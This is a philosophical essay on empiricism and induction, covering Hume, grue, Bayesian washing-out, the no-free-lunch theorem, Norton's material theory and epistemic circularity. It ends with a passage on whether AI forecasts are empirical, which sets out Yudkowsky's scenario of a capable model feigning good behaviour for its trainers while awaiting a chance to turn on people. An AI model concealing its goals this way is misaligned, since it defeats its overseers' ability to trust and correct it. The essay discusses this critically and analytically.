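The dispute continued in 2025 and 2026. *Realism and Ontology in Quantum Mechanics and String Theory* (2025) notes that no formulation of string theory yet allows physicists to derive its observable consequences directly from its basic principles. According to *Polydoxon Transformations and Scientific Reward in Physics* (2026), calling a theory simple or finely tuned does not change whether it is empirically viable, but may reasonably change how much credence it gets and whether physicists pursue it. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) argues that Dawid's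 appeal to past success can support the preference for theories that do not need finely tuned constants only where that preference already had a structural basis, not where it is a matter of taste.

### Which version scientists defend

Both sides in Munich claimed to be defending empirical science. The cosmologist Sean Carroll, who supports theories of many universes and wants to drop falsifiability, also says that no theory should be judged correct solely because it is beautiful or reasonable. Norton concludes that the critics and defenders share a conception of science but disagree about whether particular theories meet its standards.

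When scientists have had to define science for outsiders, they have usually described a requirement for scientific work without ruling out other kinds of knowledge. In the late 1990s, the US National Academy of Sciences wrote in reply to creationists that explanations not based on empirical evidence are not part of science. In 2008, the Academy and the Institute of Medicine added that "Science is not the only way of knowing and understanding." A federal judge in Pennsylvania called the restriction to testable, natural explanations a "self-imposed convention" in a 2005 ruling that a school district could not teach intelligent design as science.

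These statements fit a rule much better than they fit strong empiricism. But they were meant to keep creationism out of classrooms without offending religious parents, so they may be more conciliatory than what many scientists privately think. Norton believes that the overwhelming majority of scientists are optimistic about how far evidence can support claims beyond what they observe, but he offers this as his impression, without a count. Even a survey that asked scientists whether electrons exist would not settle the question, because a scientist who says yes might accept Norton's thesis that only experience can support such a claim, or might think, like Gell-Mann, that beauty supports it too.

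The physicist Edwin Kemble used the word "empirical" throughout his 1937 textbook of quantum mechanics but described the wave function, the theory's central quantity, as "merely a subjective computational tool". A physicist who agrees with Kemble and one who thinks the wave function is real can follow the same rule for scientific argument, run the same experiments and publish in the same journals.

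## Whether experience alone can support a prediction

The result of an experiment concerns only the particles or crystals tested. Even scientists who agree to settle their arguments by experiment have to go beyond that result to predict the next one, and the positions in this debate divide first over what entitles them to do so.

Hume, as we have seen, could find no argument that does. His reasoning has three steps:

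1. To predict a new case, we have to assume that it will resemble the old ones.
2. Reasoning alone cannot prove this assumption, because there is no contradiction in supposing that nature will change.
3. Past experience cannot support it either. Someone who argues that the future has always resembled the past, and therefore will again, is already assuming that the future resembles the past.

We could try to escape the circle by justifying the assumption with another rule, but that rule would need justifying too, and so on without end. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton credits Karl Popper with the fullest statement of this regress.

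Ancient sceptics already knew that predictions sometimes fail. Sextus Empiricus warned against concluding that every animal moves its lower jaw, because he believed the crocodile moves its upper one. We can live with such surprises if they are rare, but if Hume is right, we have no good reason to expect them to be rare.

### Why "expect more of the same" is not yet a rule

Even if we ignore Hume and expect more of the same, we still don't know what to expect, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before the year 2100 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If emeralds go on being green, the first new one that miners dig up in 2100 will be green, but if they go on being grue, it will be blue.

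The objection that "grue" has a date in its definition and "green" does not depends on which words a speaker learned first. Goodman also defined "bleen", which applies to blue things that someone examines before the date and to green things that no one examines before it. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "grue if someone examines it before 2100, and otherwise bleen".

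The problem also arises with ordinary words. Around 1900 Marie Curie isolated a tenth of a gram of radium chloride and announced what its crystals look like in general. As Norton points out in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference* (2022), she could equally have concluded that all radium chloride is in Paris, or that it comes in tenths of a gram. Her sample had those properties too, so anyone generalizing from a sample has to know which of its properties to generalize.

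### Ten black balls

Choosing probabilities involves a similar decision. Suppose a bag holds only black and white balls. Someone draws a ball ten times, putting it back each time, and all ten draws are black. How probable is it that the eleventh ball will be black?

She might start by treating every sequence of colours as equally probable. Of the 2,048 possible sequences of eleven draws, only two begin with ten blacks, one ending in black and the other in white. The probability that the next draw is black is therefore 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 after a thousand blacks.

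The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace instead treated every proportion of black balls in the bag as equally probable. His rule gives the probability of another black as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k blacks in n draws, which is 11/12 after ten blacks in ten draws. His assumption makes every total from no blacks to eleven blacks in eleven draws equally probable, at 1/12. Eleven blacks can happen in only one way, so that sequence has probability 1/12. Ten blacks and one white can happen in eleven ways, so the sequence with the white ball last has probability 1/132. After ten blacks, another black is therefore eleven times as probable as a white.

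Both assumptions seem fair because each treats all possibilities as equally likely, but they differ on what counts as a possibility. The ten draws are the same in both cases, so the difference between 1/2 and 11/12 comes entirely from the assumption. Experience with other bags might show which assumption to use, but only if this bag resembles them. Some disputes over AI forecasts are similar, in that people share the same evidence but start from different assumptions.

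### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert proved a general result of this kind about machine learning, in which a program uses labelled examples to make predictions about new cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is either always good or always bad.

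Suppose someone has tasted five of eight kinds and all five were bad. Each of the other three could be good or bad, which gives eight possibilities. The table shows how many mistakes three predictors would make in each case.

| The three untasted kinds | Predicts all bad | Predicts all good | Predicts only the first good |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad, bad, bad | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| bad, bad, good | 1 | 2 | 2 |
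| bad, good, bad | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| bad, good, good | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| good, bad, bad | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| good, bad, good | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| good, good, bad | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| good, good, good | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Every other predictor also averages 1.5 mistakes out of 3, because whatever it predicts about a kind is right in four of the eight rows. Wolpert concluded that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average. Programmers often test several methods on examples they have held back, then use the one that did best. By Wolpert's reasoning, they would be equally justified in using the one that did worst. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has called such results a radical version of Hume's scepticism.

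The theorem holds only under certain conditions. It counts mistakes only on new cases, since a predictor that remembers the five tasted kinds will do better on those kinds than one that does not. Each mistake must count equally, because the result can fail under other ways of scoring. The predictor must be a fixed procedure that uses only the data. The average must give the eight rows equal weight, or weights that are symmetrical in a similar way. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021) adds that the theorems apply only to certain aspects of learning from labelled examples.

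Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no good reason for the equal weights, and argue that they amount to assuming that learning is impossible. The first way of treating the bag had the same effect. If every row is equally probable whatever the five tasted kinds were like, tasting them tells us nothing about the rest. We should expect all predictors to do equally well in a world where nothing can be learned. But Wolpert can reply that we cannot rule out such a world by reasoning alone.

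Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a more modest conclusion, that no procedure can learn successfully in every situation from data alone. Many standard methods also require the user to supply a model, meaning a set of candidate rules such as "good when hot" and "good when bright", and they pick the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. Given enough examples of the right kind, this rule will probably perform nearly as well as the best in the set, which is not true of the rule that makes the most mistakes. The methods are therefore justified relative to the model. Sterkenburg (2023) defends Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, in a similarly qualified way. If none of the candidate rules is good, however, even the best will be of little use, and the methods do not provide a way to find better ones.

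### What rationalists conclude

Rationalists argue that if every prediction needs an assumption besides the data, at least one assumption must be a priori, because any assumption learned from experience would have needed an earlier one. Russell reached a similar conclusion about the limits of experience but did not adopt the rationalists' account of how we know such principles.

The American philosopher Laurence BonJour (*In Defense of Pure Reason*, 1998) argues that we can know a priori that a long and steady record probably has some explanation other than coincidence, and that the most likely explanation is a lasting regularity. If half the balls in a bag were white and half black, the chance of drawing ten black balls in a row would be one in 1,024. A better explanation for such a run is that all or nearly all the balls are black. BonJour claims to know a priori that black is likely on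 the next draw given the record, but not that the next ball will be black, which is contingent.

A critic can propose that the bag contains a mechanism that turns the balls white after the tenth draw, which would also explain the ten black balls. BonJour would say this explanation is less likely, and most people would agree, but his argument works only if we can know this without having learned it from ordinary bags.

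Earlier claims to a priori knowledge of nature give some reason for caution. Kant thought the truths of Euclid's geometry were certain because they came from our way of perceiving the world. *Small-e empiricism Defined and Defended* points out that physicists have since found that space is not exactly Euclidean. BonJour's principle is safer because it concerns only what is likely, but this also makes it much harder to check.

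Empiricists who say that only experience is evidence could accept an a priori principle about what the evidence supports, as long as the principle itself does not count as evidence. Those who say that all knowledge comes from experience have to reject it. Norton's thesis applies only to contingent statements, so it does not rule out BonJour's principle if that principle is necessary, as BonJour thinks. But Norton still rejects the use of such a principle, because he thinks empiricists contradict themselves if they use an a priori principle to go beyond what they have observed.

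### When starting assumptions wash out

Bayesians represent a person's confidence in a hypothesis as a probability, which she revises as evidence comes in. They accept that everyone starts with assumptions, but argue that these often matter less as the evidence accumulates.

Suppose a woman and a man both think either all or half of the balls in the bag are black. She starts at 1,000 to 1 against all black, and he starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour. A black draw is certain if all the balls are black and has probability 1/2 if half are, so each black draw doubles the odds in favour of all black. After ten black draws, the woman's odds are about even. After twenty, they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour, while the man's are about a billion to 1. His odds are still a million times hers, as they were at the start, but both now expect the next ball to be black.

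This works only under certain conditions:

- Each of them must give the true hypothesis some probability at the start, because if it starts at zero no evidence can raise it.
- They must agree on how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence.
- The hypotheses must differ over evidence that will actually arrive.
- There must be enough evidence to overcome the starting odds, and no fixed amount is enough for everyone.

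The person who treats every sequence of colours as equally probable fails the first condition. In effect, she is certain that each draw is like the toss of a fair coin. She gives zero probability to any bag with unequal proportions, so a thousand black draws do not change her prediction.

A sceptic will concentrate on the third condition. "Every draw will be black" and "every draw will be black until the thousandth, and white after that" make the first thousand draws equally probable, so those draws don't change the odds between them. The next draw will separate them, but by then someone can propose a change after the two-thousandth. If a woman gave "always black" some probability at the start, she will eventually become confident of it as black draws continue, because she gave less and less initial probability to all the later changes that remain possible. How soon this happens depends on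 how she divided that probability, so her starting assumptions can still matter a great deal for the next draw, even if they may stop mattering over an unlimited run.

Norton also doubts that a probability can represent having no evidence at all. In Norton's example, our evidence does not help us decide among a hundred possible outcomes, so we give them roughly equal probabilities. We then become about 99 per cent sure that the truth is one of the first ninety-nine, although we started with no evidence for anything. Norton thinks the philosopher Peter van Inwagen made this mistake in explaining why there is anything at all. Van Inwagen reasoned that only one possible world is empty, while very many contain something, so an empty world is as improbable as anything can be. A Bayesian can reply that starting probabilities are only personal opinions. But then it is unclear when, as evidence comes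 in, these probabilities stop being opinions and start to measure support.

### Norton's local facts

Norton rejects the assumption that there must be one general rule for going beyond the evidence. According to his material theory of induction, facts about the particular subject justify each inference, and scientists learn those facts from experience.

The main example in Norton's (2014) *The Material Theory of Induction Stated and Illustrated* is Curie's radium chloride. He describes how she treated tons of uranium ore and carried out several thousand crystallizations to obtain a tenth of a gram. In her 1903 doctoral dissertation, she wrote that crystals of radium chloride look exactly like those of barium chloride, and she meant this of all radium chloride, though hardly anyone had seen any.

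Haüy's principle, named after the French crystallographer René Just Haüy, justified this. Under this principle, each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic crystal form. "Form" here means one of seven families, which crystallographers define by the axes of the crystal and took a long time to find. Table salt usually crystallizes in cubes, but in the presence of urea it can crystallize in octahedra, so a chemist who generalized from the shape of one crystal could make a false prediction. Both shapes belong to the cubic family, and one sample entitles a chemist to generalize about the family. The principle holds only generally because some substances have more than one type of crystal.

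On this view, we find out which properties to generalize by studying the subject matter. Norton says crystallographers' work doesn't support generalizing "grue", and probably doesn't support generalizing "green" either. All emeralds are green only because gemmologists refuse to call a stone an emerald unless it is green.

Norton's second example is the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. The next number could be 9 if these are the right-hand page numbers of a book, or 2 if they are the first decimal places of 359/2645. We cannot choose without knowing where the numbers came from. Galileo found them in the distances that a falling body covers in successive equal intervals of time, and he reported that the ratios are the same whatever interval we use. If we double the interval, the distances become 1 + 3, 5 + 7 and 9 + 11, or 4, 12 and 20, which are again in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5.

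That fact leaves only laws in which the total distance grows as some power p of the time, since no others keep the same ratios when the interval changes. If the body falls 1 unit of distance in the first interval, it falls 2^p in the first two together, and therefore 2^p − 1 in the second. Galileo's figure for the second interval was 3, so p must be 2. One ratio then fixes the law, with no appeal to simplicity. But the fact about intervals is itself a generalization, and it isn't true of a body falling through air, which approaches a steady speed. Galileo's inference was therefore only as good as his reasons for thinking it held for the motion he was studying.

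The same approach applies to the bag. If we know that the manufacturer puts balls of only one colour in each bag, one black ball is enough to predict the rest. If we know that someone filled the bag at random from a large mixed supply, we can calculate probabilities. If we know nothing about the bag, Norton would say that ten black balls do not yet support a prediction.

### Whether the regress returns

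Scientists also need a reason to accept Haüy's principle, which is a broader generalization than Curie's. If experience supports it only with the help of further facts, Hume's regress seems to return.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in 2010 that, on Norton's theory, nobody could have begun to reason inductively. Before people had any inductive knowledge, he says, they knew only particular facts, such as that a certain piece of bread had nourished someone. To generalize from these, they would have needed to know a suitable general fact already, and they knew none.

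Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, compares science to an arch, whose upper stones need scaffolding until the others are in place. Scientists can adopt a general hypothesis provisionally and use it to draw conclusions, but then they have to find support for it or give up the conclusions. In a mature science, the parts support one another. Astronomers who fit an ellipse to the observed positions of Venus can rely on Newton's law of gravity, and the fact that planets follow such orbits supports Newton's law in turn. As support for the conservation of energy, Norton points to pendulums, steam engines, melting ice and batteries, which the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz discussed in a popular lecture in the winter of 1862–63. Norton considers this search for support ordinary science, not an endless series of rules for justifying rules.

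This explains well how people could start from guesses and end up with a science, but it is less convincing as an answer to Hume. Before the eleventh draw, we could provisionally suppose that the balls are all one colour, or that they change colour after the tenth draw. These hypotheses predict different colours, so the draw will refute at least one of them. Norton argues that when theories compete, an advantage for one weakens its rivals, and that further evidence eventually favours a single theory. But that requires the rivals to disagree about something already observed. The hypothesis that nature will follow our present science until tomorrow and then change agrees with that science about everything so far.

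Norton can answer that no known fact supports a change tomorrow, while many facts support our present science. He is right by the standards of science, and he thinks we have no other standards. Anyone who accepted Quine's reply to the farmer with the barometer should accept Norton's too. Russell would still ask why facts about the past are a reason to expect anything tomorrow.

Skeels also objects, in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, that if a fact can justify an inference whether or not the scientist knows it, then defenders of a general rule can say their rule is justified as long as nature is in fact uniform. The scientist would also still have to decide which inferences to make. If she does have to know the fact, she presumably learned it by induction, and the justification is circular again. Norton replies that his theory concerns logical relations between statements, not anyone's beliefs. A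 deduction is valid even if the person making it has never studied logic. That is a fair defence of the theory as logic, but anyone making a prediction needs to know which facts hold.

### Evidence that only compares hypotheses

The philosopher Elliott Sober agrees with much of this. In 1988 he argued that observations support a hypothesis only in combination with background theory. We expect the sun to rise because of what we know about the motion of the planets, not because of a general principle that nature is uniform. But he did not think we could trace this support back to observations that need no background theory. Norton reports that Sober concluded this view "sustains Hume's skeptical thesis" even though it undermines Hume's argument.

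Sober also proposed a modest position called contrastive empiricism. On this view, observations can only favour one hypothesis over another, and how strongly they do so depends on the ratio of their probabilities under the two hypotheses. Ten black draws have a probability of 1 if all the balls are black and 1/1,024 if half are, so they favour the first hypothesis by a ratio of 1,024 to 1. But the draws have a probability of 1 under both "all black" and "black for ten draws, then white", so they favour neither of these over the other.

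This lets an empiricist say what the draws show without assuming anything about how nature will behave in future. But she has to accept the rule about ratios, and she cannot predict the eleventh ball from the ratio alone.

Percy Bridgman, who imagined the shrinking universe, once considered the idea that the world came into existence five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories. He thought that since nobody could prove otherwise, such a world was not meaningfully different from an ancient one. Norton calls this a fallacy, arguing that there is no specific evidence for a recent creation, whereas geology and biology provide abundant evidence that the world is old.

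By Sober's test, the evidence favours neither hypothesis, because the fossils and memories we have are equally probable under both. Fossils show that the world is old if they formed as geologists describe, and under the rival hypothesis they did not. Norton can reply that geologists have good evidence for their account, but we would have the same evidence if the rival hypothesis were true. A Bayesian can also prefer the ancient world, but only because she found the alternative less credible before she considered any fossils.

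## Whether a method may be supported by its own results

Quine supports empiricism with physiology, and Norton supports it with physics and the history of science. People learned all of this by observation, so both philosophers rely on experience to show that we learn about the world through experience. Participants in the debate also disagree about whether this is legitimate.

### Epistemic circularity

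Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, imagines someone who wants to show that sense perception is reliable. She could collect a large sample of beliefs that people formed by looking and listening, and count how many are true. To check the belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, she has to look out of the window or ask someone else to look. A camera would not help, because somebody has to look at the photograph. She might find that 97 per cent of the beliefs are true and conclude that perception is reliable, but she has relied on perception for every check.

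Her premises are about particular birds and trees, and none of them mentions reliability, so she has not assumed her conclusion as a premise. An argument that does, such as "Perception is reliable, therefore perception is reliable", is useless because anyone can "prove" anything that way. But she is entitled to her premises only if her eyes are reliable, and in accepting what she sees she acts as if they are. Alston calls an argument epistemically circular when we have to rely on a source of belief to get the premises for concluding that the source is reliable.

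Less direct arguments for the reliability of perception also rely on perception. People who trust their senses make successful predictions and generally agree about what is in front of them, but they look to find out whether a prediction succeeded and listen to find out whether others agree. Alston thinks it plausible that every good argument for the reliability of perception relies on perception somewhere, and that the same is true of memory, introspection and reasoning. He calls a source of belief "basic" if every good argument for its reliability relies on that source.

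Alston nevertheless thinks that a circular argument can justify its conclusion. If a woman seems to see a goldfinch and has no reason for doubt, she is justified in believing one is there, even if she has never wondered whether her eyes are reliable. She can then use that belief as evidence that her eyes are reliable. Alston rejects the demand that she first justify trusting her eyes, because it has no natural stopping point. Whatever extra condition she meets, we can ask whether she is justified in thinking that beliefs meeting it are usually true.

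### The crystal ball and the fuel gauge

Suppose a fortune-teller asks her crystal ball whether it is reliable, and it answers "yes". The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared this kind of test to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston later admitted that if crystal-gazing is reliable, its own record can show that it is. He called this "a stone instead of bread", because we wanted to know which sources to trust and this doesn't tell us.

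*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013) uses a puzzle to show how little we learn by asking a source whether it is reliable. Raymond is visiting an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?", and the stranger says yes. A knight would say yes, but so would a knave, and a fool would say it half the time. If Raymond began by thinking the three equally likely, the chance that he has met a knight rises only from 33 to 40 per cent. If he asks the question ten times and always hears yes, he can practically rule out a fool, but a knight and a knave are still equally likely. To tell them apart, he has to ask a question whose answer he already knows.

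The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a less obvious case in 2000. Roxanne has no idea whether the fuel gauge in her car works. One day it reads "full", so she believes the tank is full and concludes that the gauge was right on this occasion. The next day it reads "¼", and she reasons the same way. After many days she notes that the gauge has never been wrong and infers that it is reliable. Philosophers call this reasoning bootstrapping.

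Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If the gauge works, Roxanne got her beliefs about the fuel from a reliable gauge, her beliefs about the readings from reliable eyesight, and her conclusion by ordinary induction. The reliabilist seems forced to accept that she now has good reason to trust the gauge, although she has done nothing to check it.

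Barnett thinks that Roxanne and Raymond both make the mistake of trusting a source, on any subject, without already having reason to think it reliable. Requiring such a reason makes sense for gauges and strangers, because we can check them in other ways. If we required one for all our sources at once, we could never begin, since we would need a reason to trust our eyes before using them, and another to trust whatever gave us that reason. The philosopher James Van Cleve has argued that any theory strict enough to rule out bootstrapping leads to skepticism.

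### Checks that a method could fail

In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum finds a more specific fault in Roxanne's procedure. Before she starts, she can know that she will conclude that the reading matches the tank, whatever the gauge reads, so her investigation could never end against the gauge. Titelbaum calls this a "no-lose investigation" and argues that a correct theory of justification should not allow such an investigation to support anything.

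It doesn't help if the evidence happens to be true. In Titelbaum's example, a king wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing inventions if he doesn't. The jester is a ladies' man and every story is true, but the king has learned nothing, because he would have heard similar stories either way.

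Roxanne could instead check the gauge against a dipstick. If a broken gauge showed one of five levels at random, it would match the dipstick on one day in five, and the chance of ten matches in a row would be about one in ten million. Ten matches would therefore be strong evidence that the gauge isn't broken in this way. But if she compares the gauge only with beliefs she took from it, ten matches are certain whether it works or not. The same criticism applies to Alston's sample of perceptual beliefs if each belief serves as its own check, since the score would then always be 100 per cent. A score such as 97 per cent is possible only if someone looked again and sometimes saw something different.

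Douven and Kelp (2013) argue in *Proper bootstrapping* that a few modest restrictions are enough to stop this objection to reliabilism, so we need not reject all reasoning of this kind. This matters for empiricism because scientists' support for observation is circular in Alston's sense but is not a no-lose investigation. Observers keep finding that some observations are wrong. In 1610 Galileo reported that Saturn had lobes, and later "ears". As *Small-e empiricism Defined and Defended* explains, his telescope was too weak to resolve the rings. Astronomers discovered the mistake by observing and could explain its cause.

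Scientists can also compare methods that work by different physical processes. Roxanne can read the dipstick by eye and then feel with her finger how far up it is wet. A fault in her eyes is unlikely to produce the same error in her finger, so agreement between them is better evidence than a second look. If our senses were randomly unreliable, we would expect constant disagreement. The philosopher Alvin Goldman has suggested that randomly unreliable eyesight would show itself through many inconsistent beliefs.

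A consistent error is harder to detect, as Raymond found with the knave. In his half of the symposium with Strawson, Bealer points out that if all of a person's observations were unreliable but happened to fit together into a theory, she would have no way to discover that they were unreliable. Checking one sense against another reduces the ways we could be wrong, but it cannot rule out that all our senses are wrong together. The comparison also relies on memory and inductive reasoning, so a sceptic about either can reject the result.

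The argument also cannot persuade someone who rejects all observation, since that person will not believe that the finger and the eye agreed. Alston accepts that an epistemically circular argument cannot move anyone who doesn't already trust the source, at least in practice. But it can help a person who relies on her senses every day and wonders whether that is reasonable, as nearly everyone who asks the question does. It doesn't help if she has a specific reason for doubt. If she suspects that she is colour-blind, for example, she needs some test other than looking at more colours.

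### Whether intuition is in the same position

Rationalists face the same question, because Bealer uses intuitions about evidence to argue that intuitions are evidence. An empiricist who objects that only intuition supports intuition must explain why she trusts perception, which only perception supports. If she demands outside support for every source, she must give up perception and memory along with intuition. On this argument, neither side wins, because each can support its method with that method's own results but cannot defend it to someone who rejects it.

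Intuition also does reasonably well on the test that Roxanne's gauge failed, because it can expose its own mistakes. People found out that the naive comprehension axiom is false by reasoning from other things that seemed obvious. Intuition does less well on independent checks, since we have none for intuitions about knowledge or evidence. We do have one for elementary arithmetic, because we can predict by calculation that seven apples and five apples will make twelve, and then count them.

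The argument against a draw appeals to what the two methods have achieved. Norton says that when observation conflicts with another way of learning about nature, observation always wins. Naturalists who doubted that a duck-billed mammal could exist had to accept that one did when they examined a platypus. Many physicists have found quantum mechanics deeply implausible, including Einstein, who said he could not believe that God "plays dice", but Norton thinks only new experiments could overturn the theory.

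Rationalists and empiricists can both compare predictions from pure thought with observations, as Norton does with Kepler and Eddington, without assuming that empiricism is true. Both sides agree, for example, that astronomers settled the number of planets by looking. A rationalist who gave observation no authority could reasonably object that this lets observation judge its own success. Bealer can't make that objection, because he counts experience as evidence and thinks that science explains it well.

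The comparison covers only contingent claims about nature, however, and in arithmetic we trust the calculation over the observation. If someone counts seven apples in one bag and five in another, tips them together and counts thirteen, we tell her that she miscounted or that an apple was already on the table. Quine would say we protect arithmetic because so much else depends on it, while a rationalist would say we can see that it must be right. *Intuition, Thought Experiments, and the A Priori* observes that empiricists and rationalists broadly agree that people know logic, mathematics and science, but disagree about where that knowledge comes from. A good record in mathematics therefore favours neither side until we know what produces mathematical intuitions.

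Experience has a far better track record than unaided reason on questions such as how many planets there are or how fast galaxies recede, which is a reason to prefer it for those questions. Track records do not decide between the two on questions of logic, or of what counts as a good reason, because observers have no separate way to check the answers.

### Which charges of self-defeat remain

Suppose first that a method may be supported by its own results, provided that those results could have counted against it. Russell's charge that nobody could know empiricism to be true would then lose most of its force, for the reason Quine gave. Whether the evidence is strong enough to justify the word "only" would become an ordinary question. Induction could also be supported by its past successes, a move Hume rejected in the third step of his argument.

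Three charges survive even so:

- **The verification principle.** No observation seems to bear on it, and permission to use circular evidence is no help where there is no evidence.
- **Big-E empiricism.** If experience teaches us nothing beyond its own content, it cannot teach us that this is true of all experience.
- **The claim that only experience is evidence.** If Bealer is right that an empiricist relies on intuition to apply this principle, she is using a source that she has excluded, which is a different fault from circularity. She can escape it if Kornblith is right that such judgments come from experience.

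If circular support is never acceptable, Russell's charge succeeds, and no empiricist can justify the claim that experience is our only source of knowledge. But then Bealer can't justify the claim that intuitions are evidence either, and nobody can justify trusting memory. Bealer might say that his principle is self-evident. Alston considers a similar reply and answers that anyone who makes it would still have to show that self-evidence is enough, using premises that need support in turn. He thinks that if we insist on defending every premise, we cannot finish defending any belief.

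The strict standard therefore gives no reason to prefer rationalism to empiricism. An empiricist who adopted empiricism as a stance, or who simply followed Strevens's rule, would not contradict herself under this standard, because she would not be claiming to know anything about the sources of knowledge. But she could not give Strevens's reason for following the rule, since he learned from historical records that it works.

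## Arguments over whether forecasts about AI are empirical

Nobody has observed a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people at nearly everything), so every forecast about one goes beyond experience. Forecasters disagree about how far beyond it they may go. Some think the most alarming predictions depend on long, untested arguments. Others reply that people who claim to rely on evidence alone are also relying on a theory without noticing it.

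### Distrust of armchair reasoning

People who distrust theory can appeal to Hume, who argued that Adam could not have told from the look of water that it would drown him. By the same reasoning, they can say, we can hardly work out from the idea of a superintelligence what one would do. In his essay "Of Commerce", Hume also advised people making practical plans not to "connect too long a chain of consequences together", since something was sure to happen that would upset their reasoning.

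Hume's argument doesn't favour optimists, though. Adam could not have worked out that water was safe to drink, either. If we can't know what a cause will do until we have watched it operate, we have no more grounds for being almost certain that a superintelligence would be harmless than for being almost certain that it would kill everyone.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its approach "Empiricism in AI safety" in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It argues that the range of possible AI systems and failures is "difficult to traverse from the armchair alone", and that researchers who rely on theory may focus on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. Anthropic still sees a role for theoretical work, so its empiricism is a research policy, not a claim that only observation is evidence. The company also warns that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones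 until very powerful systems exist. It therefore says it should act as if it may be in a bad scenario until it has sufficient evidence that it isn't.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, made a similar point in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Pessimists usually argue that companies train AI models on many kinds of tasks, that gaining power helps with almost all of them, and that sufficiently capable models will therefore learn to seek power and take it from people. Amodei thinks they mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. Their argument assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal, but Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up many humanlike motivations from the text they learn from.

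Amodei accepts a more moderate version of the worry. He argues that models already develop many strange behaviours, that some of these will be coherent and persistent, and that some of those may be destructive. For example, a model that has read many stories about rebellious machines might come to expect that it will rebel. People can think the risk is real without knowing which scenario will happen. Zvi objects in his blog reply, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, that Amodei calls the more worried people "quasi-religious" instead of engaging with their arguments.

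### The Ponzi scheme

Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, attacked a certain use of the word "empirical" in his March 2024 dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*. In it, a spokesperson for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated announces that everyone who invested with its manager, Bernie Bankman, got back 144 per cent of their money two years later, a return of 20 per cent a year. He calls it a purely empirical prediction that the next investors will do equally well, and says that anyone who doubts it must believe elaborate theories about Bankman's hidden motives and accounts.

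A character called the Epistemologist answers that the past payouts alone don't show what the future payouts will be. The Spokesperson also needs to claim that if earlier investors did well, later ones will too. Nobody has observed that claim to be true, just as nobody has observed the future payouts.

Some invented figures show why the payouts can't settle the matter. Suppose a fraudulent manager takes £100 from his first investors and puts it in a drawer. Two years later he owes them £144, and by then new investors have given him £200. He pays the £144 and has £156 left. After another two years he owes the second group £288, collects £400 from a third group, pays the second group in full and has £268 left. Every investor due a payment has received the promised return. But in two more years he will owe the third group £576, and if nobody new invests, he can pay less than half of it.

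An honest manager who earned 20 per cent a year would have made the same payments as Bankman. The payments are about equally probable whether he is honest or a fraud, so they favour neither hypothesis. Anyone deciding whether to invest has to use other knowledge, such as how hard it is to earn 20 per cent every year, and how often people pay early investors well in order to attract later ones. If there are twenty frauds for every honest manager with such a record, the odds are twenty to one that Bankman is a fraud, however many payouts he has made. This knowledge also comes from experience, but of other managers.

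The Spokesperson also complains that the Epistemologist's theory is unfalsifiable because it does not say whether the scheme will collapse within two years. The Epistemologist replies that a single toss could refute the claim that a coin always lands heads but not the claim that it is fair, and that this is no reason to think every coin we find in the street always lands heads.

A third character, the Scientist, still feels that "the same will happen again" involves less theory than "it will all collapse". The Epistemologist asks whether the least theoretical prediction is then that Bankman will keep paying 20 per cent a year until the end of the universe. The Scientist says no, since a nuclear war, for example, would stop the payments, but he has to bring in physics to say so. He then suggests predicting only within the context of the observations. The Epistemologist answers that someone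 could assign all our measurements of the electron's mass to the context "before 2025" and refuse to extend them to later years. This is close to Goodman's problem about grue, since "the same context" means nothing definite until someone says which differences matter.

The Epistemologist concedes that when we have a long series of measurements and know nothing else relevant, as with the electron's mass, the best prediction is that the next measurement will match. But we know a great deal about people and money that bears on Bankman's returns. His company also chooses which figures to show, so an investor who looks only at those figures lets the seller decide what counts as evidence.

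### From payouts to well-behaved models

Yudkowsky then applies the argument to the claim that future AI models will be pleasant because present ones are mostly pleasant to their users and have not tried to wipe anyone out. He sketches a series of stages, which he admits is a great simplification. Early models are too weak to consider turning on people. Somewhat stronger ones may talk about it, and companies train them to stop talking about it. A later model is clever enough to work out what its trainers want to see and shows them that, whatever its goals are. Its good behaviour is then like Bankman's early payouts, because a model that shares human values and one that is waiting for a chance to turn on people would both behave well.

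The argument works against anyone who treats good behaviour by a model capable of deception as proof of good intentions, but it doesn't show that we can learn nothing from the behaviour of weaker models. If companies had found it almost impossible to make early models follow instructions, pessimists would reasonably have taken that as a bad sign. By the same reasoning, the companies' success should reassure us at least slightly, because it is evidence of how well training works.

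The comparison with financial fraud is also weaker than it looks, because investigators have exposed many frauds and we know roughly what they look like, while we have no comparable record of AI systems that seemed friendly and later seized power. We still have to rely on background knowledge to judge AI systems, but much of that knowledge consists of disputed theories about what training does to a model.

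### Whether anyone argues like the Spokesperson

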